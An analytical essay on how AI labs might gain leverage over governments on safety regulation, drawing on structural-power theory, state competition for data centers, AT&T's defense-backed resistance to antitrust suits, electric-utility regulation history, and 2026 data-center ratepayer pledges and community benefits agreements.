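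A lab's threat to withdraw from a government contract over safety testing is credible only if the contract earns the lab less than the testing costs it. So a lab has the most leverage when the contract is a small part of its business but the agency depends on it for much of its work. AT&T's defense work similarly protected its American telephone monopoly for decades. A government can limit its dependence by keeping a second supplier in regular use, though it has to pay for both.

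Culpepper (2016), in *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics*, points out that dependence usually runs in both directions. Governments rescued large banks in the financial crisis because their economies couldn't do without them. But the largest American banks earn most of their money in the United States, so they depend on the goodwill of American regulators. Kalaitzake (2022), in *Structural Power without the Structure*, describes research which found that banks with larger profits abroad could more easily ignore their own government's threats. An American lab with customers all over the world has some of this freedom, but Washington controls federal land and chip exports as well as its own contracts.

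### Influence without lobbying

In the cases so far, the lab has had to make an offer or a threat, but the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in the 1970s and 1980s that business often needs neither. *Business Power and Social Policy* (Hacker and Pierson, 2002) explains why. Private companies decide where and how much to invest, and do so only if they expect a profit. Voters' jobs and incomes depend on those decisions, and voters punish politicians when the economy does badly. Politicians therefore avoid policies that might discourage investment, even if no company has asked them to. Lindblom compared the market to a prison because it punishes governments automatically. Political scientists call this the structural power of business.

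This differs from regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the industry instead of the public. A politician under the pressure Lindblom describes may dislike the industry and never speak to its lobbyists. The theory suggests that a governor might abandon an AI audit bill just from reading how much technology companies plan to spend on data centers, even though nobody had offered or withheld anything as a bargaining chip.

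The main objection to Lindblom's theory is that business often loses. Rich democracies all have market economies, yet they tax and regulate companies very differently, and their governments sometimes pass laws that most companies oppose. A theory that predicts constant pressure in favor of business can't easily explain why some rules pass and others don't.

Hacker and Pierson argue that structural power varies with how easily companies can move and whether politicians believe they will. It is weak when a policy barely affects profits or hurts some companies while helping others. Politicians who fear losing investment also learn only that there is a problem, so companies still have to lobby over the details. Many safety rules should provoke little of this fear, since a duty to publish a safety plan hardly changes the profit on a data center campus, but strict limits on training would provoke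 a great deal.

Kalaitzake defends a view closer to Lindblom's original one. He argues that structural power works mainly by keeping some options from being considered, and that business can still lose many fights over the rest. Labs might lose a vote on transparency, for example, while no legislature seriously considers licensing. This theory is plausible but hard to test, because a proposal that nobody makes leaves no record and may be missing for other reasons.

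Hacker and Pierson warn that the policies companies support in public may not be the ones they want. A lab that endorses a transparency law, for example, may believe in it, or may expect an audit law if the transparency law fails. Its statements from before any law looked likely are better evidence of what it prefers.

### Governments competing for the same campus

Structural power should be strongest where companies can move most easily, and they can move between American states much more easily than between countries. Hacker and Pierson tested this on social policy before the New Deal, when most of it was left to the states. State officials feared that pensions or unemployment insurance would drive employers away. By 1929 only six states had passed old-age pension laws, and roughly 1,000 people nationwide received payments. Compensation for workplace injuries spread quickly from 1910, but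 95 percent of the employers that the National Association of Manufacturers surveyed that year supported it. After the Depression moved these decisions to Washington, Congress passed the Social Security Act in 1935.

Bidding against each other weakens the states' position. Suppose two states have equally good sites and the campus is worth 10 to each. If one offers the lab 1, the other can offer 2, and the bidding can continue until the winner has given away nearly all of that value.

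A state may still find the safety rule worth keeping, because it has to bid 3 more than a rival without the rule but its public gains 5. That changes when most of the benefit goes to people outside the state. A rule that makes a model less useful for cyberattacks or biological weapons protects people everywhere. If the state's own residents receive only 1 of the 5, the state would pay 3 to gain 1, and it will drop the rule. A national government would count far more of the benefit.

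States compete for data centers. Hong (2026) reported in *Big tech is investing millions in data centers* that 36 of the 50 offer tax incentives for them. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, accuses developers of crossing town, county and state borders to find weaker rules. It cites a project that met opposition in Memphis, Tennessee, and moved just over the border to Mississippi, close enough to affect the same air and water. The institute wants Congress to set national conditions on data centers while letting states add stricter ones.

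OpenAI asked Washington to override state rules, probably because competition for campuses does little to stop them. The old social programs raised the cost of employing people in a particular state, whereas rules about testing models or publishing safety plans mostly apply to the developer wherever it builds. Following dozens of different state laws would also cost more than following one federal law, and the federal alternative on offer in 2025 was voluntary.

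In 2026 many states began to cut back the tax exemptions they had used to compete for data centers. Collins (2026), in *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions*, reported that repeals and changes could raise the cost of new data centers by 7 percent or more. By September, Amazon, Meta and Google also risked losing existing decades-long exemptions, according to Hindustan Times' *States That Gave Data Centers Billions in Tax Breaks* (2026). These cuts give other states an opportunity to attract projects. Leaders of all four states bordering Indiana had paused their exemptions or backed cuts to them, and Indianapolis Business Journal asked in *As neighboring states sour on data centers, will Indiana cash in?* whether the projects would go to Indiana instead.

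Voter opposition to data centers is a large part of what gives governors leverage over labs. In a Pew survey of 10,548 American adults, 60 percent said they would be uncomfortable with a new data center in their area, as did 54 percent of Republicans and people who lean Republican (Gibbs, 2026, *Map shows states welcoming data centers, and those pushing back*). A lab's threat to build elsewhere has no force if the governor sees no value in the campus. But these voters are worried about electricity bills, the environment and life near the site, so a governor with more leverage is more likely to demand cheaper power for households than an audit of the lab's models.

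## How defense work protected the telephone monopoly, 1913–1984

A government that depends on a company may be reluctant to regulate it. The history of the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) is a test of that idea. AT&T ran most of the American telephone network for much of the twentieth century, and from the Second World War onward the armed forces relied on it for radar, weapons engineering and communications. The Justice Department sued to break up the company in 1949 and again in 1974, and the Defense Department sided with AT&T both times. AT&T remained intact after the first suit but gave up three-quarters of its assets to settle the second.

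### The bargain of 1913

AT&T's first bargain with the government had little to do with defense. After Alexander Graham Bell's basic telephone patent expired in 1894, independent companies set up local exchanges. AT&T had by far the best long-distance network and refused to connect them to it, which made it hard for them to keep customers. It also bought many of them, and in 1909 it acquired roughly 30 percent of Western Union, the dominant telegraph company.

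By 1913 the Justice Department was considering an antitrust suit against AT&T, and Postmaster General Albert Burleson wanted the government to own the telephone network. That December, AT&T vice president Nathan Kingsbury wrote to the Attorney General with a set of promises, according to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*. AT&T would sell its Western Union shares, stop buying competing telephone companies when the federal regulator objected, and let independent companies use its long-distance lines. In return, the government did not sue.

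AT&T kept more than it gave up. It still owned Western Electric, which made its equipment. It didn't have to connect its local exchanges to rival local exchanges, or its long-distance lines to those of other long-distance carriers. It could also keep buying independent companies if it sold independents as many subscribers as it acquired.

The letter, later called the Kingsbury Commitment, was a trade. The government wanted AT&T to connect the independent telephone companies to its network. AT&T could refuse unless a court ordered it to, but it offered to do so to avoid a suit. The commitment was voluntary, although the Justice Department could still have sued if AT&T had broken it.

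Congress relaxed the limit on buying competitors in 1921, and over the next 13 years the regulator approved 271 of the 274 purchases AT&T proposed. *The AT&T Case* (Kauper, 2009) dates the change of attitude to 1913, when the government accepted that the network would work best as a regulated monopoly. From 1934 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulated AT&T's rates.

### A lawsuit and a weapons laboratory

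The Justice Department's suit of January 14, 1949, was about telephone equipment. AT&T's local telephone companies bought all their equipment from Western Electric, which had more than 90 percent of the market. The government wanted the court to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split it into three competing companies. The government also wanted AT&T to buy equipment through competitive bidding and to license its patents to other companies for reasonable fees (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*).

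Four months later, the government asked AT&T to run a nuclear weapons laboratory. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, had inspected the country's weapons laboratories and found that the large stockpile of ready bombs it had expected didn't exist. Much of the work of turning the bomb into a practical weapon took place at Sandia, a branch of the Los Alamos laboratory in Albuquerque, New Mexico. The University of California managed Sandia and wanted to stop. A senior executive of Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, studied Sandia for the commission and agreed that it needed an industrial manager. On May 13 President Truman wrote to AT&T's president, Leroy Wilson, asking the company to take over Sandia as "an exceptional service in the national interest".

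Wilson pointed out that the Justice Department was trying to break up the same combination of research and manufacturing that made AT&T suitable for the job. According to Sandia Lab News' *Timeline shows key negotiations that launched Sandia Lab* (2019), he also told the commission's leaders when they visited on May 30 that AT&T already had a lot of defense work and preferred to run Sandia without profit or fee.

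Furman (1988), in *Contracting in the National Interest*, reconstructs what happened next from letters and memos. A general who had been at the meeting reported that AT&T would take the job "providing the Commission can establish the position relative to pending antitrust action". A week later the commission's lawyers met two senior Justice Department officials, who agreed that the antitrust suit was no reason to hold up the contract. Wilson also wanted the record to show that the government had approached AT&T, and wanted Truman to hear his concerns. After David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, spoke to Truman, Wilson wrote in a private memo that Lilienthal had indirectly suggested the Justice Department did not plan to press the suit. Wilson accepted on July 1.

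This was close to a tacit understanding. AT&T made its acceptance conditional on an assurance about the suit, but it got a clear assurance only that the contract could go ahead, along with a hint from an official who didn't control the case.

Furman doubts that AT&T's main motive was to influence the suit. The Justice Department refused even to postpone it, although in practice the case stood still until 1951. Furman was writing for Sandia while AT&T still ran it, so this favorable reading deserves some caution. The documents show that Wilson was determined not to let Sandia hurt AT&T in court, and he may also have hoped that it would help AT&T's case.

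### How AT&T kept Western Electric

Sandia and AT&T's other military work gave the company an ally in the Defense Department. In early 1952, during the Korean War, AT&T got the case frozen with the department's support, on the grounds that the war effort needed the company. Truman, whose Justice Department had brought the suit, was still president.

The Eisenhower administration was more sympathetic to AT&T. Stanley Barnes, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, had inherited 144 cases and wanted to resolve as many as he could quickly, according to History of Computer Communications' *The U.S. vs. Western Union Lawsuit*. By then AT&T was also building missiles, and Defense Secretary Charles Wilson told Attorney General Herbert Brownell that separating Western Electric from AT&T would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation".

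In July 1953 he wrote to Brownell, urging him to drop the suit. AT&T had prepared the letter itself, according to evidence that a federal judge cited almost thirty years later (Bolling, 1983, *AT&T Aftermath of Antitrust*).

Brownell asked AT&T to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury". In June 1954 the company sent a list whose only major item was patent licensing. In December 1955 the Justice Department said it would consider a settlement along those lines, and on January 24, 1956, the two sides announced a consent decree, an agreement that a court makes binding. Kauper writes that Brownell and AT&T agreed to the decree at a private meeting in a resort hotel.

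AT&T kept Western Electric and accepted two main limits:

- It had to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge to almost anyone who asked, and its later patents for a reasonable fee.
- It could not enter any business except regulated telecommunications and work for the government.

Antitrust officials called the decree a major victory. Barnes thought confining AT&T to a regulated business was enough to prevent excessive prices and keep it from shutting out other suppliers. A House subcommittee investigated the decree and in 1959 called it "devoid of merit", because AT&T still controlled the company that supplied its equipment. The subcommittee blamed the Defense Department's lobbying and Brownell's lack of interest in pursuing the case.

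Investors seem to have liked the way the talks were going. Watzinger and colleagues found that AT&T's shares outperformed those of other companies in the Dow Jones index by about 11 percent in early 1954. The sharpest rise came in March, the same month as a memorandum about a meeting between Brownell and AT&T's managers. The announcement of the decree had little effect.

The Defense Department was not solely responsible for this outcome. The Eisenhower administration was friendlier to business than Truman's had been. AT&T was the largest private company in the world, with 598,000 employees, so a botched breakup would have been politically dangerous. California's regulators had also concluded that Western Electric charged 45 percent less on average than independent manufacturers. The best evidence that defense work had its own effect is the 1952 freeze, which AT&T won from an administration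 that wanted to break it up.

### What the free patents did

The patent licenses were a valuable concession, but they did little for competition in telephone equipment. Bell Labs had invented the transistor and the solar cell, and 58 percent of the patents AT&T had to license were mainly useful outside telecommunications.

Watzinger and colleagues counted citations to measure how much other companies built on these patents once they were free, since new patents have to cite the earlier patents they build on. They compared 4,533 AT&T patents from before 1949 with 70,180 patents from other owners, matched by publication year, technology and number of citations up to 1949. From 1949 to 1954, other companies cited the two groups at nearly the same rate. The rates diverged in 1955, by which time companies could have known that a settlement was coming.

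From 1955 to 1960, other companies cited each AT&T patent about 0.135 times a year. Judging by the comparison group, the figure would have been 0.115 without the decree, so the increase was 17 percent, or roughly 940 extra citations across all 7,820 patents. Start-ups and individual inventors cited the patents 32 percent more often, and large, old companies about 6 percent more often. The additional inventions were worth an estimated $5.7 billion in 2017 dollars. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that nobody would have made any of them without free access to AT&T's patents.

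The researchers checked whether AT&T's patents had become more useful around 1955 for some reason unrelated to the decree, such as the growth of the computer industry. They looked at General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and ITT, which already had their own patent agreements with AT&T and gained nothing from the decree. These four companies didn't cite the patents any more than before. The effect also remained when the researchers left out computer patents.

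Innovation didn't increase in telephone equipment, the subject of the suit. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) found a lasting increase only in other industries. Any manufacturer could now use AT&T's technology to make a telephone, but AT&T's local companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else.

The decree therefore gave the public something useful but left the original problem in place. An AI lab could make a similar trade by, for example, offering universities free computing time in exchange for a legislature dropping a requirement for outside audits. The universities would benefit, but the lab's models could go without outside checks.

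### The 1974 suit

The 1956 settlement caused "a firestorm of public criticism", according to the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, and many Justice Department lawyers had been waiting since the 1960s for another chance. Kauper, who ran the antitrust division from 1972 to 1976, thought the settlement itself had harmed competition by keeping AT&T out of the computer business.

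New technology had also created competitors. MCI could carry long-distance calls by microwave, but it needed AT&T's local exchanges to reach customers, and AT&T refused to connect it. AT&T also resisted letting customers attach their own equipment to its lines, even after the FCC ruled against it in 1968. FCC commissioners and staff told Kauper's division that AT&T was "unregulatable" and that the only people who fully understood the company worked for it.

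The Justice Department sued AT&T on November 20, 1974. It asked the court to separate Western Electric from the company, and the local telephone companies from the long-distance business.

AT&T argued that the 1956 decree had already settled the matter and that only the FCC had authority over it, but the courts rejected both arguments. The company also asked Congress for a law restoring its monopoly. The bill failed after AT&T's heavy-handed campaign alienated the chairman of the House subcommittee responsible for telephones, according to History of Computer Communications' *Antitrust, Computer Inquiry II and the Break-up of AT&T*.

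### The Pentagon's objections

The case went to trial in early 1981, just as Ronald Reagan took office. Bolling, an Army colonel who managed military communications, describes in detail the Defense Department's attempts to stop it.

On February 21 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wrote to the Attorney General that the command and control of nuclear weapons depended heavily on AT&T's network. He then told a Senate committee that he had urged the Justice Department to dismiss the suit, and in April his deputy repeated the request in writing. William Baxter, the Stanford law professor who had just taken over the antitrust division, told reporters the next day, "I do not intend to fold up my tent and go away".

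In June, Defense Department staff wrote a longer assessment with help from AT&T and other companies. They argued that AT&T could restore service quickly in a war or disaster because it alone planned, built and repaired the whole network. They said separate companies would have less reason to plan together, and that no contract could make up for that. They predicted that a breakup would have "a serious short-term effect, and a lethal long-term effect". AT&T's lawyers then offered the assessment as evidence. The judge, Harold Greene, sharply criticized the Defense Department for dealing with the defendant, but eventually admitted the assessment.

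Defense officials lobbied for AT&T out of their own interest because they believed a breakup would harm the armed forces. The company therefore had no need to threaten to stop serving the military.

### Why the breakup happened anyway

On January 8, 1982, AT&T agreed to give up its 22 local telephone companies. It kept its long-distance business, Western Electric and Bell Labs. The Justice Department agreed to lift the 1956 limits on what businesses the company could enter.

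The Pentagon still depended on AT&T almost as much as before, but different people now decided the case. Brownell had wanted to settle the first suit. In 1981 the Attorney General and his deputy both had past ties to AT&T and had to stay out of the case, which left Baxter in charge, reporting to the White House. Baxter had no military responsibilities, and he wanted to separate the parts of AT&T that needed regulation from those that could face competition.

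AT&T also had good reasons to settle. Greene had refused to dismiss the case after hearing the government's evidence, so the company risked losing Western Electric as well as the local companies. It faced about 60 private antitrust suits, and Congress was considering legislation that might have been worse for the company than Baxter's offer.

The 1956 decree had also become a burden, because it kept AT&T from selling computers freely while computers and telephone networks were merging. AT&T's chairman, Charles Brown, wrote in the annual report for 1979 that the company needed to be free of the decree's constraints. The concession that had helped AT&T stay whole in 1956 gave it a reason to accept a breakup in 1982. After that, the Pentagon was defending an arrangement that the company had agreed to end.

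Greene received more than 600 comments as he decided whether the settlement was in the public interest. The Defense Department objected again, but its past lobbying counted against it. Greene described the 1953 letter that AT&T had prepared and wrote that AT&T and the two departments had cooperated since the 1950s "in a manner that does not instill confidence" that they were only protecting the public. He still took the Pentagon's practical concerns seriously. The settlement required the local companies to set up a single point of contact for national security and emergencies, and Greene said he would check its funding and authority when he reviewed AT&T's plans.

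The breakup took effect on January 1, 1984. AT&T lost its local companies but continued its weapons work, running Sandia until 1993.

### What dependence bought, and how far the comparison goes

Defense support helped AT&T avoid a breakup for 28 years after the 1956 decree, although nobody knows whether the government would have won the suit that the decree settled. In exchange, AT&T licensed its existing patents for free, stayed out of other industries for 26 years, and ran Sandia without profit. The government's need for the company grew after the deal, contrary to the obsolescing bargain theory, which predicts that a company loses bargaining power once it has made its investment. The protection covered only AT&T's structure, and the FCC kept regulating its rates throughout.

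AT&T owned the only national telephone network, so the Pentagon had no alternative. Several AI labs sell comparable models, so a government can replace one of them more easily, at least at first. But AT&T already had a regulator that controlled its prices and knew something about its business, though not enough. AI labs have no equivalent, and a government that came to depend on one would have less experience of telling it what to do.

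The most important difference between the AT&T dispute and disputes over AI safety rules is that the AT&T dispute was about competition. The Pentagon fought hard against splitting up the company because that would have changed what it was buying. Requirements to test models or report accidents would leave the supplier intact, and a military customer might well want its models tested. The Pentagon would have a much stronger reason to oppose limits on training, which could leave it with weaker models than a rival's. The military also does not always side with its suppliers. It backed AT&T for three decades but came into dispute with Anthropic.

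Delay may also do more harm with AI than it did with telephones. AT&T's monopoly did harm mostly by limiting choice and slowing innovation, and a court could still end it in 1984 after decades of delay. If a government put off a safety rule for that long and a model helped someone make a biological weapon in the meantime, no later settlement could undo the deaths.

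## How electric utilities traded service for regulation, and what data-center pledges copy

American electric companies asked for regulation and got local monopolies in return, unlike AT&T, which accepted limits on its business to end lawsuits. Under this arrangement, called the regulatory compact, a utility accepts a duty to serve and controlled prices in exchange for a protected territory and a fair return on its investment. In 2026 seven technology companies promised to pay for the electricity their data centers use, and some of their promises resemble the utilities' side of the compact.

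### Insull's proposal

On June 7, 1898, Samuel Insull, head of the Chicago Edison Company, spoke to the electric industry's trade association as its president. A power company then needed a city's permission, called a franchise, to run wires along its streets. Cities often gave franchises to several competing companies, and some reformers wanted cities to own the power plants themselves.

Insull opposed both policies in the speech, which Bradley (2010) reprints in *The Insull Speech of 1898*. He argued that competition made electricity more expensive, because rival companies built duplicate plants and frightened investors charged them more for capital. Interest was by far a power company's largest cost. He wanted government to give one company exclusive control of each territory and to set its prices at "cost plus a reasonable profit". A company in a safer position would pay less for capital,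 so its customers would pay less for power.

Most other utility executives disliked the idea at first, according to Bradley, but Insull won them over in the following years. In 1907 Wisconsin and New York passed laws creating powerful state commissions. Wisconsin's commission, which other states copied, could set prices, decide whether a new company could enter a market, and control the construction of new plants. Twenty-seven more states had passed similar laws by 1914, according to Geddes's *A Historical Perspective on Electric Utility Regulation* (1992).

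A utility with a protected territory also had to serve everyone in it who applied on reasonable terms. Because of this duty, it couldn't threaten to cut off the city when it disliked a commission's decision, though it could go to court.

### The rate formula

Commissions decide how much money a utility may collect from its customers each year:

*allowed revenue = operating cost + (rate of return × invested capital)*

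Operating cost includes fuel, wages, taxes and depreciation. Invested capital, or the rate base, is roughly what the utility has spent on plants and wires, minus depreciation. Suppose a utility has $100 million of invested capital and operating costs of $20 million a year, and the commission allows an 8 percent return on that capital. The utility may collect $20 million plus $8 million, or $28 million. If it sells 400 million kilowatt-hours, the average price is 7 cents per kilowatt-hour.

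The same example illustrates Insull's argument about interest. If competition made investors demand 10 percent, the company would need $30 million, and the price would be 7.5 cents.

The formula gives a utility a reason to build too much, since another $10 million of equipment adds $800,000 a year to its allowed profit. It also puts existing customers at risk. If the utility spends $50 million on a plant for a large new customer that never arrives, its allowed revenue rises by $4 million, and everyone else pays 8 cents instead of 7. The industry calls this a stranded investment, and it is one of the main worries about data centers.

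When setting prices, a commission can refuse to count spending it considers unwise. Commissions did this often after the 1970s, when fuel and construction costs rose and demand for electricity slowed. They also held prices down under pressure from consumer groups. By 1981 utilities were earning 3.91 percentage points less on their shareholders' money than they paid in interest on new debt. Geddes concluded that a mutually beneficial compact was "illusory". But the commissions had real power, since they imposed heavy losses on an industry that had originally wanted commission regulation.

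### Did the commissions serve customers?

For decades most economists assumed that state commissions kept electricity prices down. George Stigler and Claire Friedland tested this in 1962. About a third of the states had no commission before 1920, so Stigler and Friedland compared prices in regulated and unregulated states in the early 1920s, adjusting for income, urbanization, fuel prices and the share of power from hydroelectric dams. The difference was under 5 percent, too small to distinguish from chance.

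Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, explained in the Chicago Booth Review (1993) that George Stigler and Claire Friedland had miscoded the variable for regulation and used the wrong kind of logarithm in their study of electricity regulation. The corrected figures, from the same data, imply that regulation lowered prices by about a quarter and raised output by more than half, though the result was still statistically weak.

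Gregg Jarrell's 1978 article, *Demand for state regulation of the electric utility industry*, found that states with lower electricity prices were the first to create commissions. If the purpose had been to protect customers, the first commissions should have appeared where monopolies charged the most. Geddes reports that the states that adopted regulation between 1912 and 1917 had 45 percent lower prices, 30 percent lower profits and 25 percent higher output per person beforehand than the states that waited, after adjusting for differences in cost and demand. After regulation, prices in the early states rose by 25 percent and profits by 40 percent. The price increase is probably relative to other states, since later researchers describe Jarrell's finding as a slower fall in prices.

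Jarrell's result could explain Stigler and Friedland's corrected result. If prices in some states started 45 percent lower than in the rest and then rose 25 percent, they would still be about 30 percent lower. Someone comparing only 1920s prices would then credit the commissions with low prices that competition had produced. This arithmetic is rough because the studies made different adjustments.

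Higher prices don't prove that the utilities had captured their regulators. Once a company had sunk its money into plants and wires, city officials could threaten to let in a rival unless the company paid a bribe, or they could slash its prices when its contract expired, a local version of the obsolescing bargain. State commissions may have protected companies from this, and higher prices may have paid for more construction. John Neufeld tested this explanation in 2008 and found that it fit the data better than the pursuit of monopoly profits did. Giberson, in *Origins of State Electric Utility Regulation*, liked the argument but asked why protecting investment from corrupt cities required giving each company a monopoly.

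Lyon and Wilson (2012), in *Capture or contract?*, tested the two explanations by looking at how much utilities built. Utilities should have built more if commissions mainly protected investment, but less if commissions mainly protected monopolies, which would charge more, sell less and need fewer plants. Lyon and Wilson used census data for every fifth year from 1902 to 1937 and controlled for population growth, manufacturing and existing capacity. They found that utilities built less under state regulation, and estimated that the average regulated state would have had 75 percent more generating capacity in 1937 without it.

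That estimate depends heavily on the fastest-growing states. The figure is 195 percent for California and 2 percent for New Hampshire, and in the simplest version of the model the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Still, the evidence leans toward Jarrell's view that regulation served the utilities more than their customers, at least in the early decades. When an AI lab asks for regulation, it makes sense to check what protection the lab would get from it.

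### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. Anthropic did not, and ITPro's *Trump makes AI firms pay for power* connected its absence to a dispute with the government over military uses of its models. The text of the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) has five terms:

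1. Companies will build, bring or buy new power supply for their data centers and pay its full cost.
2. They will pay for all the new power lines and other delivery equipment their data centers require.
3. They will negotiate separate electricity rates with utilities and state governments, and pay for the power and equipment brought online for them whether they use it or not.
4. They will hire locally and set up training programs.
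5. They will work with grid operators and, whenever possible, make their backup generators available during shortages.

The third term is closest to the compact because the companies accept special prices in exchange for a reliable supply. However, they promise to negotiate those prices "voluntarily", whereas a utility has to charge what its commission allows.

President Trump declared the commitments national policy in the *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (White House, 2026), which sets no penalty for breaking them. In Latitude Media's *Energy industry greets White House data center deal with a shrug*, an analyst said federal regulators have no authority to enforce the pledge and called it "basically a big press event" unless somebody turned it into contracts or tariffs. A tariff is a schedule of prices and conditions, approved by a commission, that binds both the utility and the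 customer. State commissions could adopt the pledge's terms, but the pledge doesn't require them to.

On July 23 the White House added nearly 200 signers to the ratepayer protection pledge, including utilities, developers and governors (Merino, 2026, *Trump expands ratepayer protection pledge*). The total later passed 300. The new signatures are also voluntary, and the 23 governors who signed promised to follow the principles only "to the greatest extent possible". The White House presents the expansion as an answer to doubts about enforcement, since the signers now include state officials and utilities that can carry out the terms.

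North Carolina's attorney general, Jeff Jackson, made the same point after the utility Duke Energy signed the pledge. He asked the company to repeat its promise to the state commission "in writing, where it can be enforced", according to Carolina Journal's *Duke Energy signs pledge to shield ratepayers from data center costs*.

Many of the binding versions of the pledge's terms came before it or developed separately. Twenty-five utilities have adopted or proposed tariffs with similar terms for very large customers, according to Latitude Media's *Why energy bills keep rising*. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) concluded that these tariffs are the strongest legal tool now available for protecting utilities and their customers from failed projects. A White House official told Politico that the pledge partly formalized what the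 companies were already starting to do. It is therefore hard to tell how much difference the pledge has made.

The second term may be the hardest to keep. A single transmission line serves thousands or millions of customers, and about twenty years ago regulators stopped assigning the cost of large lines directly to whoever made them necessary, according to R Street Institute's *State utility laws are the primary barrier*. A company could pay for the line to its own site and still leave other customers with much of the cost of strengthening the wider grid.

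### Paying for a gigawatt, used or not

Virginia has already made a version of the third term compulsory. In November 2025 its commission created a separate rate for customers that want 25 megawatts or more. They must pay for at least 85 percent of the transmission and distribution capacity they contract for and 60 percent of the generating capacity, even if they use none of it. They must also sign contracts of at least 14 years and put up millions of dollars in collateral per megawatt, according to Klaus and MacCarthy's *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement* (2026).

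If a lab's partner contracts for one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) and the site never opens, the partner still pays for 850 megawatts of wires and 600 megawatts of generation. Suppose the fixed costs are $100 million a year for the wires and $250 million a year for the power plants. These figures are invented and exclude fuel, which the customer pays for only when it uses power.

| Share of the contracted power the site uses | Virginia's rule | The pledge, kept in full | Left for others to cover under Virginia's rule |
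|---|---|---|---|
| None | $235 million | $350 million | $115 million |
| 70 percent | $260 million | $350 million | $90 million |
| All | $350 million | $350 million | $0 |

At 70 percent, the site pays the minimum for wires, because it uses less than 85 percent of them, and pays only for the generation it uses. Unless the utility can sell the spare power to someone else, its other customers or its shareholders cover the amount in the last column.

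The pledge is stricter than Virginia's rule on paper, but a Virginia utility can take a customer to court, and the pledge gives nobody that right. Fourteen years of minimum payments would come to about $3.3 billion in this example, but utilities usually spread the cost of a power plant over 30 years or more, and the pledge sets no minimum period. Some of that cost could go unpaid, since one market research firm estimated that as much as half of the large data center capacity announced for 2026 might never be built.

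The promise is cheap for the company. By the Carnegie estimates, a one-gigawatt site would bring in roughly $2 billion a month at full capacity, so the whole $350 million is less than a week's sales. If paying it gets the site connected a few months sooner, the company gains far more than it spends.

Klaus and MacCarthy, writing for the Brookings Institution, argue that the companies also hoped to make it politically safe for officials to support data centers, but they doubt it will work. (Brookings receives donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft.) In a Gallup poll, seven in ten Americans opposed building data centers, but only 15 percent of the opponents mentioned electricity costs. Half mentioned the effect on resources, and 14 percent said they had negative views of AI itself, which the pledge does not address.

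### The Lancaster agreement

Some towns have gotten terms they can enforce. A community benefits agreement is a contract in which a developer promises money or other benefits to a community, and the community agrees to support the project or at least not oppose it. The best-documented example for data centers is in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, where the city council took up an agreement in November 2025. *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements*, by the think tank FAS, described it as the only data-center agreement that was both fully signed and publicly posted.

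The developers plan three data centers on the sites of two former printing plants. The first tenant is CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out computing capacity for AI. The main terms last twenty years, according to Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* (2026) and the City of Lancaster's *About the Community Benefits Agreement*:

- The developers pay $20.25 million in installments, split between an economic development fund and a city fund for clean energy and sustainability.
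- Neither campus may use more than 20,000 gallons of city water a day. The previous user averaged 100,000 to 125,000.
- Neither campus may be louder at nearby homes and parks than the background noise before construction.
- All the electricity must come from clean sources, which the contract defines to include buying renewable energy credits.

The energy term is weaker than it sounds because a credit certifies only that renewable power was generated somewhere, so the buildings can run on ordinary grid electricity. The City of Lancaster's draft *Community Benefits Agreement* (2025) also lets an owner pay to avoid the full requirement. If only 80 percent of a building's power qualifies, the owner makes a one-time payment of $2.5 million or $5 million, depending on the campus, and has no further energy obligation for that building. At 60 percent, the payment doubles. A $10 million letter of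 credit, which is a bank's promise to pay the city, secures the money.

The noise limit applies to each campus separately, so two campuses could both comply even if their combined noise exceeded it. Other duties are vague, such as a promise of "good faith efforts" to hire local workers. A residents' group complained that it received the agreement only two days before the council voted.

Even so, Lancaster has remedies that no signatory of the federal pledge faces. After giving notice and time to fix a violation, the city can ask a court to order compliance or shut down the data centers. If a developer sells a site, the buyer takes on the same duties. The contract gives the city grounds to sue, though a small city may struggle to pay for a long lawsuit.

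The payment is small compared with what the developers and their tenants stand to gain. The site will start with 100 megawatts of power, according to REBusinessOnline's *CoreWeave Lancaster AI Data Center*, and may grow to 300. Lancaster's $20.25 million equals the cost of about two weeks' delay at a 100-megawatt site, based on Carnegie's estimate. A city that can credibly threaten to delay a project for months could probably ask for more.

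### What officials may accept

According to Hoplamazian's *Want an animal shelter?*, bribery law makes it difficult for a local government to accept benefits explicitly in exchange for approving a project. Officials can still sign binding agreements about harms the project may cause, such as limits on its use of water and electricity or a requirement that the developer pay for the fire and ambulance services it will need.

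Constitutional law has a similar effect. Since 1987 the Supreme Court has required a condition on a building permit to have a real connection to the project's effects. A condition without that connection can count as taking the owner's property without compensation.

Companies often make gifts instead, which avoids an explicit exchange but leaves the town with nothing to enforce. In Saline, Michigan, once it was clear that a $43 billion Stargate data center would go ahead, the mayor showed Oracle and the project's other developers the city's recreation center. Shortly before the groundbreaking, OpenAI, Oracle and other companies offered $10 million to renovate it. The mayor thought they were plainly trying to win the town over, and said the gift had done little to change residents' minds.

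In Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, a developer proposed giving every household $10,000 in return for approval to build a data center for Amazon. Some residents called the offer a bribe, and it was plainly a bargaining chip. In Osage County, Oklahoma, a volunteer fire department turned down a $250,000 gift connected to a Google project, though the gift exceeded the department's annual budget.

These rules make it hard for a town to bargain over AI safety. Noise and water use are local harms, but a dangerous model could do damage anywhere, so a town would struggle to show that outside testing of models has much to do with a particular building. A state or national government has more options because it can pass a general law or set terms for leasing its own land.

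### Protection without oversight

Insull offered governments control over the price of electricity, which was the public's concern, and said what he wanted in return. The resulting commissions could order a utility to change its prices, and they kept that power after the industry came to regret it.

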